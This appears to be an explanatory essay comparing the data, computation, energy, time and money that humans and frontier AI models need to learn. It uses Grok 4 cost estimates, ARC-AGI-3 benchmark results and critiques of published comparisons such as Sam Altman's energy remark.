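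The result is sensitive to the rate of progress. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best run length would be 4.6 months. The formula also assumes that a run can't adopt new methods or hardware after it starts. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips partway through, with some engineering effort, so it leaves budget growth out of its estimate.

Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so once runs reach the limit, developers would need to add chips faster to maintain that growth. A person's education has no comparable limit, because delaying it by a year would not provide a better brain to educate.

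### The price of a training run

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final training run cost $490 million and reaches that figure in two ways. The first treats xAI as if it had rented its chips:

246 million chip-hours × about $2 per hour ≈ $490 million

The second method starts from the purchase price of the chips. It estimates how long they keep their value as better ones appear, charges the run for the part of that period it used, and adds the cost of power. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, Grok 4's electricity cost between $25 million and $62 million, so the hardware accounts for most of the total. The two methods agree on the price of a chip-hour, but both rely on the same uncertain number of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't make the total much more reliable.

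An estimate based on rental prices can also leave out part of the hardware. The Register (2019) estimated that AlphaStar's training cost $3.24 million, based on 384 chips running for 44 days at Google's public price of $8 an hour each. This omits the roughly 1,800 ordinary processors that ran the matches. It also uses a price meant for outside customers, although Google owns DeepMind, which trained AlphaStar.

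According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier training runs is growing 3.5-fold a year. If the cost of the most expensive run has followed that trend since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it would reach about $3.1 billion by the end of 2026.

### Experiments and abandoned runs

A final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' total spending on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

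| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' research totals from stock-market filings, but estimated the cost of the final runs from the amount of computation each run used. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

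If Grok 4's final run was between 9.6% and 22.6% of xAI's spending on the project, the full computing cost was between $2.2 billion and $5.1 billion. Nobody outside xAI knows the actual share. These percentages shouldn't be used to estimate the project's total computation from that of the final run, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations.

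Staff add to the cost. Based on figures Epoch AI collected, MiniMax's payroll was about a third of its spending on research computing, and Z.ai's was about two-fifths. Those payrolls cover all employees, including those who have nothing to do with training.

A comparison of learning from birth excludes the cost of experiments, just as it excludes the energy they use. But a company deciding whether to develop a model would have to pay for those experiments, so it must count them when calculating whether the model will repay its cost.

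### The price of a person

The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes the standard official estimate of the cost of raising a child in the United States. Its *Families Projected to Spend an Average of $233,610 Raising a Child* (2017) projects that a middle-income married couple will spend $233,610 on a child born in 2015, from birth through age 17. The estimate is $174,690 for lower-income families and $372,210 for higher-income families, according to Farm Progress (2017). USDA's *Expenditures on Children by Families* still lists the 2017 report as the most recent.

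The estimate counts only what parents spend. It leaves out taxes that pay for public schools, and university costs are also excluded, as USDA's *Parents Projected to Spend $245,340 to Raise a Child Born in 2013* (2014) explains for the previous edition. A fuller total therefore needs some assumptions:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Parents' spending, raised by an assumed 40% for inflation since 2015 | $327,000 |
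| Thirteen years of public school at an assumed $16,000 a year | $208,000 |
| Four years of university at an assumed $30,000 a year | $120,000 |
| Total | $655,000 |

Much of this money buys things other than skill. Parents pay for food, housing, transport and health care, which a child would need even without learning anything. School and university account for $328,000, but some of that pays for supervision, sports and meals. The parents' share also includes some child care and education, so the total can't be divided neatly between living and learning.

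The total also leaves out unpaid work. Youth Today's *Expenditures on Children by Families* (2017) concludes by describing its figures as parents' direct expenses. If parents spent three hours a day teaching and caring for a child for 18 years, and their time was worth $15 an hour, that would add about $296,000. Developers also get unpaid help. People wrote most of the public text in a training corpus for other reasons, and no estimate of a training run's cost includes their time.

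### Spreading the cost over many copies

For a single worker, the machine loses badly. Grok 4's final run cost about 750 times as much as raising and educating one person. But a second person costs nearly as much to educate as the first, while a developer can copy a trained model's parameters for almost nothing. If training costs F and the developer runs n copies, each copy's share is F/n. When one copy does the work of one person, and educating a person costs h, the machine breaks even at:

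n = F/h

| Machine's training cost | Copies needed against the full $655,000 | Copies needed against $328,000 of education | Copies needed against the full cost, if developers replace the model after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, $490 million | 750 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| With research, low estimate, $2.2 billion | 3,300 | 6,600 | 130,000 |
| With research, high estimate, $5.1 billion | 7,800 | 16,000 | 310,000 |

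The last column accounts for how long the training stays useful. A person's education can support forty years of work, so $655,000 comes to about $16,400 a year. Customers may abandon a model within a year for a better one. Replacing the model every year therefore requires forty times as many copies. A copy that works day and night might do the work of about four people, which would divide every figure in the table by four.

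Employers don't pay for an applicant's childhood, but they do pay wages, so they care about the yearly saving from each copy of a model. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and running a copy costs $20,000. Each copy then saves $40,000 a year, and a model that cost $5.1 billion and lasts a year needs about 130,000 copies to pay for itself. If the running cost fell to $4,000, the model would still need about 91,000 copies, because most of the saving comes from the wage.

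Hardware could support far more copies than that. A summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. Dividing $5.1 billion among 33 million copies gives $155 per copy. But one developer will control only part of that hardware, and customers must have enough useful work for the copies.

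Developers can also divide the training cost by the number of tasks a model performs. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Training that person would make no sense, because a human life is short and one programmer can work on only one project at a time. A model that learned just as wastefully could repay the cost over billions of sessions. Over ten billion sessions, a $5.1 billion training cost is 51 cents per session. The developer profits if customers pay more per session than 51 cents plus the cost of running the model.

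The argument works best for tasks that many people need done. Suppose a developer spends $3 million teaching a model one office skill, paying 300 experts $100 an hour for 100 hours each. If training an employee in the same skill costs $2,000, the developer breaks even at 1,500 employees, but a company with 20 employees would save money by training its own staff. Patel accepts that some jobs involve too many unfamiliar problems for developers to prepare a model in advance. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

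Recent accounts partly test whether amortization works in practice. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. The remaining $1.8 billion was less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on computing for research and training. But part of that research went into models that Anthropic would sell the following year, so comparing costs and sales within one year understates the return. Anthropic's revenue has also been growing faster than its computing costs, at about tenfold a year according to Ostrovsky, compared with fourfold according to *The finances of AI*.

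A company that keeps developing new models keeps paying for training. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI, research and serving customers each took about half of the computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An accurate cost per task therefore has to include the continuing cost of research.

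### The falling price of training

The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly, even though the most expensive training runs keep getting more expensive. The rate is uncertain, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If so, regulators who monitor only training runs above a fixed size would have to keep lowering the threshold.

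*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of several scores on a combined set of tests, Scher measured how fast the least computation any model had used to reach that score fell over time. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. But the rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000, because some were based on only a few models.

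A commenter objected that the high average depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used computation inefficiently. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought Scher's method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests.

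Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. The cost in dollars falls faster because chips also deliver about 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Combined with a tenfold saving in computation, this cuts the cost of training by a factor of about 15 a year.

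| Yearly fall in computation | Price of matching Grok 4 after one year | People one could raise and educate for that price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $164 million | 250 |
| 10 times | $33 million | 50 |
| 50 times | $6.6 million | 10 |

These prices are for a developer who is catching up and may depend on someone else's more expensive model. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training computation. Producing DistilBERT from nothing would also require training the teacher, for a total of about 103% of that computation.

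Better data also explains much of the fall. Developers filter text more carefully and pay experts to produce examples, which reduces the computation a model needs but adds a cost that a FLOP count doesn't include. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data.

Some of the measured progress may not help small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more as training runs grow: the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Chinchilla's balance of model size and data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times, but every run in the experiments was far smaller than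 that.

### The falling price of use

A customer who uses a trained model pays for inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the price of running a test by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Among the models that offered the best score for the money between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

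Some earlier estimates were as high as 1,000, partly because they were based on the price per token, and newer models often write far more tokens before answering. A newer model can also use fewer but more expensive tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. The first used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and the second used 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, so each of the newer model's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much.

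Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate technical progress from competition by looking at models that anyone can download and run, since sellers of these models can't charge much above their costs. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimate that better methods cut the price of using a model about threefold a year.

Adding a share of the training cost to a developer's price per token can count that cost twice, because the price may already include a charge towards it. A developer calculating its own costs should add amortized training costs to the cost of running the chips, while a customer should count only the price it pays.

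Customers who always want the best model don't benefit from the falling price of older capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. Someone replacing a worker whose job stays the same can expect the machine to become cheaper each year, but a company that must match competitors using the newest models may pay more.

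## Scoring the same learner in every unit

The ratios in the earlier sections come from different machines and different skills, so they can't be used to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the units alone. With ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games, a single experiment can be scored in several units. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and tested people and AI agents (models connected to software that lets them act) on the same games.

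Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and reserves the other 55 for a competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player must cross a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player fits coloured pieces into sockets while pistons extend from the walls. The designers left out words, numbers and pictures of real objects so players would need only the innate assumptions in Chollet's list.

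### How the games are scored

An action is any move that affects the state of the game. Restarting a level counts as one, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes. Reasoning and running code don't count, however long they take. For each completed level, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

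level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

The fraction a/h is the ratio R_model / R_person with actions as the resource. Squaring the fraction penalises trial and error. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

The formula as written allows a score of 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation give the maximum as 115%. With either maximum, an agent that uses half as many actions as the baseline scores no higher than one that uses 13% fewer.

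Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. An agent that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average of the scores for all the games.

A low total score can't be converted back into a ratio of actions, because the ratio is undefined for levels the agent failed. The official test stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so every completed level scores at least 4%. In March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it must have failed most of the levels. Applying the formula to its total would give 14 times as many actions as people, which is more than the test allows.

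### The human baseline

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game once. The baseline for each level was originally the second-best player's action count. The foundation changed it to the median because one lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that a good player couldn't match. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

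The median covers only the people who finished the level. In the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) reached the end. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. The foundation also discarded or revised games that people found too hard. Both choices favour people, so an agent that matches the baseline has done better than a typical participant on games chosen because people could solve them.

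Counting only completed levels can make machines look more efficient than they are in the same way. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent whose median action count on the levels it cleared was 0.77 times the human baseline. The agent scored 59.4% overall because it failed 40 of the 183 public levels.

### Astra's results

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for the same model, each using a different harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame and passes on its moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

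The table shows some of the results. It divides the cost of each run by the 55 semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost per game | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

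At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It averaged 51.7% fewer per level, a machine-to-human ratio of about 0.48. Astra completed nearly every level, so failed levels can't explain much of this advantage.

OpenAI had shown in July how much the harness can affect a score. The official harness at the time deleted the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

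The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, who can remember their thinking from the previous move. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Even the order of the models depends on the harness. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

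### The same games in money

The foundation paid each person $115 for a 90-minute session, and people tried about nine games per session. That is about $12.78 per game, so Astra's $315 is about 25 times as much. Elsewhere the foundation reports a fee as high as $140, which would reduce the ratio to about 20.

This comparison doesn't hold the result fixed, because Astra finished nearly every game and people didn't. If 42% of people's attempts succeed, their fee comes to about $30 per finished game. Adding the $5 bonus they received for each game they solved brings the total to $35, so Astra costs nine times as much as a person. The true ratio may be lower still, because the 42% success rate comes from the public games, and the semi-private games are harder.

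ARC Prize also gives a much smaller human figure, which is what the brain's energy would cost as electricity. At 20 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 0.067 cents per game. Astra's price is 470,000 times that, but the price of using a model covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit as well as electricity. A model's price should instead be compared with human pay, and its energy use with the brain's.

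The ratio in money is also changing quickly. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes an agent that can write a small program imitating the game it is playing and use it to plan. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the agent completed all 183 levels of the public games in 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the human baselines. The run cost $2,986. Less than four months later, an updated version using GPT-6.2 Sol needed 6,626 actions and cost about $31.

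The learner's efficiency in actions had hardly changed, but its efficiency in money had improved nearly a hundredfold. At $1.24 per game, the machine cost a tenth of what the foundation paid people. However, Lehmann and colleagues developed their software on these public games. The foundation doesn't treat public scores as evidence of general ability, and has released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

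### The same games in time and energy

The foundation hasn't published how long Astra took. It says only that runs with the Provider Adapter were 3.66 times faster than standard runs, on games that Astra solved in both settings. The median successful human attempt lasted 8.1 minutes.

Smaller systems give a rough idea of machine time. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* went through the 25 public games in 8.2 hours, or about 20 minutes per game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% in nine hours on a single graphics card. If that run covered 55 games, it took just under ten minutes per game, about the same as a person who tries nine games in 90 minutes. So the machine's usual advantage in calendar time disappears, at least on modest hardware. But a company with enough chips could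 play all 55 games at once, while a person has to play them one after another.

Frieder's entry also allows an energy estimate. Suppose the card drew 600 watts throughout:

600 watts × 9 hours ÷ 55 games ≈ 98 watt-hours per game

A brain uses 3.3 watt-hours in ten minutes, so the card used about 30 times as much. Counting the whole body reduces the ratio to 6.

Astra's energy use can be estimated only very roughly. Grok 4's training used about 0.63 kilowatt-hours per dollar of cost. At that rate, Astra's price of $315 per game would correspond to about 200 kilowatt-hours, or 60,000 times the brain's energy. This is probably too high, because OpenAI's price may include profit and some of its research costs.

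| Unit | Person | Machine | Machine ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per level, Astra | Median finisher | 51.7% fewer | 0.48 |
| Money per game attempted, Astra | $12.78 | $315 | 25 |
| Money per game finished, Astra | $35 | $315 | 9 |
| Money per public game, GPT-6.2 Sol | $12.78 | $1.24 | 0.1 |
| Minutes per game, smaller systems | 8–10 | 10–20 | 1–2.4 |
| Brain or chip energy per game, Frieder's system | 3.3 Wh | 98 Wh | 30 |
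| Brain or chip energy per game, Astra (very rough) | 3.3 Wh | 200,000 Wh | 60,000 |

### What the action count leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 starts counting at the first practice session, after both the human and the model have had nearly all of their experience. The frames that GPT-6.2 Sol saw in its 6,626 actions contain about 27 million cells, or 27 million tokens at one token per cell. A pretraining corpus of 20 trillion tokens is about 740,000 times as large. At the average length of a human attempt, a person would spend 3.7 hours on the same 25 games, about 1/28,000 of the hours a twenty-year-old has been awake.

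That earlier experience may include practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that developers trained their models on large numbers of tasks resembling the foundation's older tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the colour numbering from those tests without being told it. Outsiders don't know whether the models released in September had practised on generated games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. If they had, some of the rise from under 1% to over 99% came from more preparation rather than faster learning. But OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any further training, so preparation can't account for the whole rise.

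The action count also leaves out planning. In the game with the pistons, Lehmann and colleagues' agent first assumed that every piston extends downward. Its program searched all 6,888 states reachable under that rule and found no solution. The agent then guessed that a piston extends away from the surface it is attached to, and chose a next move that would also test the guess. The search added nothing to its action count. People's mental planning isn't counted either, but the human testers had no computer to search thousands of positions for them. Astra's main results don't depend on such tools, because the foundation tested it with a code interpreter separately.

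Even so, the result weakens Patel's argument that a trained model needs a great many expert demonstrations for each new skill. These agents had no demonstrations of the games and needed less practice than the people who finished them. But the skills are small, since each game has fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize says the test doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The test also doesn't measure retention. Frieder's agents store what they learn about a game in their context and in files, not in their parameters, so they would lose it without those files.

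### A twenty-year-old and a frontier model

A comparison from birth gives very different results. The table below uses the totals from the earlier sections, extended to age 20 where necessary. The model figures are for Grok 4, except in the first two rows, which use a typical corpus of 20 trillion tokens because xAI hasn't published Grok 4's total.

| Unit | Person | Model | Ratio | Range | Favours |
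|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, converted to tokens | 200 million | 20 trillion | 100,000 | 21,000–770,000 | Person |
| Sensory bits, compressed | 4.4 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^13 | 0.018 | 0.006–0.18 | Model |
| Computation, FLOP | 6.3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^26 | 790 | 8–79,000 | Person |
| Energy | 3.5 MWh | 310 GWh | 88,000 | 8,500–88,000 | Person |
| Calendar time | 20 years | 3 months | 0.013 | 0.007–0.036 | Model |
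| Money before amortization | $655,000 | $490 million | 750 | 515–16,000 | Person |
| Money after amortization, per year of work | $16,400 | $490 | 0.03 | 0.0009–3 | Model, with enough copies |

The range for words combines estimates of what children hear with the sizes of different models' corpora. The range for computation comes entirely from the brain's unknown speed. The low end for energy counts the whole body and uses the lower estimate of Grok 4's emissions. For money before amortization, the low end adds the parents' unpaid time, and the high end compares the cost of schooling alone with xAI's possible research costs.

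The last row assumes that a million copies each do one person's work for a year, and compares this with one person's forty-year career. The model would cost three times as much as the person with 100,000 copies and the high estimate of research costs, and about a thousandth as much with 33 million copies and the cost of the final run alone.

The result for sensory bits applies only to models that learn from text alone. Comparing the model with the thousand specialists imagined earlier, who together match its breadth, would greatly reduce the ratios for words and computation.

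The rows differ because people and models use these resources in very different proportions. On the central estimates, a brain performs about 125 times as much computation per token of language as the training run does, so the ratio of model to person falls from 100,000 in words to 790 in computation. The chips together compute about 63,000 times as fast as a brain, so the model finishes in an eightieth of the time. They also draw about 7 million times as much power, which over that shorter time gives an energy ratio of 88,000. The result for words reverses when measured in sensory bits, because language is a tiny part of what a child takes in but all that a text-only model gets. The comparison in money reverses when many copies share the cost, and other resources could be divided in the same way. Among a million copies, the energy ratio would fall to 0.09 and the word ratio to 0.1, before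 allowing for how soon developers replace the model.

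## Checking a published comparison

A reader can often spot a faulty comparison from its wording or units, without knowing any neuroscience. Readers can find most of the faults by asking six questions. Asking them in order helps, because converting units can't fix a comparison between two different skills, or between learning a skill and using it.

| Are these the same on both sides? | Signs of a mismatch |
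|---|---|
| 1. Skill | One side has a narrow task and the other a broad one, or the author names no model and no test |
| 2. Phase | "To train" appears on one side, and "runs on", "answers" or "per query" on the other |
| 3. Total or rate | Watt-hours appear beside watts, or FLOP beside FLOP/s |
| 4. Starting point | "Hours of practice" appears beside "from scratch", or evolution appears on one side only |
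| 5. Encoding of data | Tokens or words appear beside bits, pixels or bytes per second |
| 6. Number of copies | One person appears beside a service with millions of users |

The third question is the easiest to settle. Dividing watt-hours by watt-hours gives a plain number, but dividing watt-hours by watts gives hours, which can't be an efficiency ratio. Matching units don't guarantee a fair comparison, though, because the energy used for a whole education and for a single answer can both be measured in watt-hours.

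### Altman on training a human

On 20 February 2026, Anant Goenka of The Indian Express interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in New Delhi. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that Goenka brought up claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges.

Business Today's *It takes a lot of energy to train a human too* (2026) gives the fullest account of Altman's reply. He called it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer a single question, because people need training too. He said this takes "20 years of life" and all the food a person eats in that time, as well as the evolution of "the hundred billion people that have ever lived". He said a fair comparison would be between the energy ChatGPT uses to answer a question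 "once its model is trained" and the energy a person uses. On that basis, he said, "probably AI has already caught up".

His remark involves four quantities. The training figure for the machine comes from Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources*, since OpenAI doesn't publish its own. The figure for one query comes from a 2025 blog post by Altman, cited in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

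| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 17.5 MWh for the whole body over twenty years, including 3.5 MWh for the brain | 310 GWh for Grok 4 |
| Use | 0.33 Wh of brain energy for an answer that takes one minute | 0.34 Wh for one ChatGPT query |

Altman is right that a comparison should stay within one row, because ratios across rows are useless. Dividing Grok 4's training energy by the energy of one human answer gives a ratio of about 900 billion in the person's favour, while dividing the person's 17.5 MWh by the energy of one ChatGPT query gives about 50 million in the machine's favour.

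His conclusion concerns only use. The two figures for use are almost equal because the example gives the person one minute to answer. A person who answers in five seconds uses 0.028 Wh of brain energy, a twelfth of the machine's figure, and one who needs ten minutes uses ten times as much as the machine. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), objects that the brain uses far less energy than even efficient models on simple queries, before counting the laptop or phone used to type the question. Wong is right about quick questions. The device matters too, since a laptop drawing 30 watts for a minute uses 0.5 Wh, more than the query itself, but a person who answers by email also needs a laptop.

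The 0.34 Wh figure is hard to check. Altman published it before OpenAI released GPT-5, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that energy use varies with the complexity of the request. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*, asks why AI companies don't disclose their energy bills if their models are so efficient. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* adds that nondisclosure agreements typically silence data-centre staff and business partners. Still, in the outside measurements, openly available models on a busy server use less energy per word than a speaker's brain. This makes Altman's "probably" reasonable for questions that take a person a minute or more, provided the two answers are equally good, a condition he didn't discuss.

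Training Grok 4 used about as much energy as 18,000 people get from food in their first twenty years. Mentioning food therefore doesn't help Altman's case unless the training energy is divided among many users.

Johar, in *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined?*, accepts the accounting point and describes another consistent comparison, which adds the cost of producing each system to the cost of running it and spreads the total over its working life. Suppose a person answers one question a minute for 2,000 hours a year over forty years:

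40 × 2,000 × 60 = 4.8 million answers

3.5 MWh ÷ 4.8 million ≈ 0.73 Wh of training per answer

Adding 0.33 Wh for the answer brings the person's total to 1.06 Wh. Ostrovsky's estimate for a free chatbot is 0.6 Wh, a little over half as much, and it already includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. A person who worked more slowly would use more energy per answer, and a model with few users would have much more training energy to count per answer.

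### Adding evolution to one side

Altman's comparison fails the fourth question when he adds everyone who ever lived to the human total. If 100 billion people lived for 30 years on average and used 100 watts each, they used about 2.6 billion GWh. Counting all of that as one person's energy use changes the ratio from 18,000 in the person's favour to more than 8 million in the machine's.

But models learn from what those people wrote. Altman's list of what they learned includes "how to figure out science", which they passed on through teaching and writing, not through their genes. If the comparison counts their energy for the human, it should also count it for the model. Adding 2.6 billion GWh to each side makes the energy of training Grok 4 and of raising one person negligible, so the ratio is about 1 whatever the two learners are like. It is more useful to leave the ancestors out.

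Altman also counts the energy used over all of human history toward one person, which fails the sixth question. Divided among the roughly eight billion living people who share that inheritance, the energy would be about 330 MWh each, or roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's training energy.

### What the critics dispute

Some critics respond to a claim that Altman didn't make. Landymore leaves out the sentence containing "once its model is trained" and attaches "measured that way" to the remark about evolution. Readers could easily conclude that Altman was comparing the energy of training a model with that of all human history. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, writes that Altman wanted to compare the energy needed to create a human expert with the energy needed to create a machine expert, a comparison in which the machine needs more energy.

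Afifi-Sabet also reports the reply that a brain runs on only about 20 watts. That is a rate of energy use, and over twenty years it adds up to the 3.5 MWh in the table, so the reply doesn't rebut the point about twenty years of life.

Other critics reject the comparison itself. The American Bazaar quotes the researcher Matt Stoller, who accused Altman of treating "a really big spreadsheet and a baby" as morally equivalent. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, said he didn't want to see technology equated with human beings. This criticism tends to combine measuring the energy that people and machines use with treating them as interchangeable in value. Johar separates the two, but he fears that the first encourages the second. Once an institution thinks of a person as a supplier of answers at a certain cost, replacing that person looks like simple efficiency.

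That concern is about how people use the ratio and doesn't affect the arithmetic. Landymore raises the more practical point that the resources people consume at least keep them fed and warm. People would eat whether or not they answered questions, and their brains keep using energy while they wait for a chatbot. The chatbot's energy therefore adds to the world's energy use even when it is less than the brain's. Altman's comparison can't show that using AI saves energy, and he accepted in the same interview that AI's total consumption is a fair concern. As Wong argues, emissions matter more for the climate than whether people or machines are more efficient.

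### Gigawatt-hours beside 20 watts

Zador and colleagues write that training a frontier language model takes on the order of 50 GWh, and in the next sentence that a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. This pairing fails both the second and third questions, because it puts the total for a training run beside the rate at which a brain operates. Dividing one by the other shows the problem:

50 GWh ÷ 20 watts = 2.5 billion hours ≈ 285,000 years

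Dividing the energy of a training run by the brain's power gives the time a brain could run on that energy. Comparing learning requires multiplying the brain's 20 watts by twenty years. The corrected comparison is that training a frontier model takes about 50 GWh, some 14,000 times the 3.5 MWh that a brain uses in its first twenty years. Comparing average power instead would make the ratio depend on how quickly the developer finished the run.

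Zador and colleagues argue that the cost of training limits who can build AI. They don't calculate a ratio, and their argument doesn't need one, but there is a risk that readers will calculate it themselves. They don't name the model, so nobody can check what it could do. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is six times higher than theirs.

The same passage contrasts a child who learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples with language models that need practically the whole internet. The skills differ, because the models use that text to learn far more than how to recognise a dog. The child has also already spent months or years looking at the world, so the starting points differ too. A fairer test would show a few pictures of an unfamiliar animal to both a child and a model that has already trained on images.

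A comparison can use the correct units and still compare one brain with a system that serves many people. Psychiatric Times (2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the thousands of watts that large language models require. Both figures measure power drawn during use, so the units match. But eight H100 chips, which together draw up to 5,600 watts, can serve many people at once. With 280 simultaneous users, each user's share of that power is 20 watts, before counting the rest of the data centre.

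### A chip as fast as a brain

An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, but it doesn't follow from these figures that anyone could train a human-level mind for very little money.

This mistakes a rate for a total. A chip that works only as fast as a brain needs as long as a brain to do the same computation:

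6.3 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = 6.3 × 10^8 seconds = 20 years

Renting the H100 would cost about $350,000, which is indeed cheap next to Grok 4's $490 million. But at a realistic 40% of peak speed, the run would take fifty years and cost about $880,000. Both calculations assume that someone has discovered the brain's learning algorithm. With the methods xAI used, one H100 would need about 28,000 years to train Grok 4.

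More chips might shorten the wait. At peak speed, 80 chips could do twenty years of brain computation in three months, but only if they could divide up the experience and combine what each had learned. Nobody knows how far a brain-like algorithm would allow that. Some learning has to happen in order. For example, a student needs to learn multiplication before advanced algebra.

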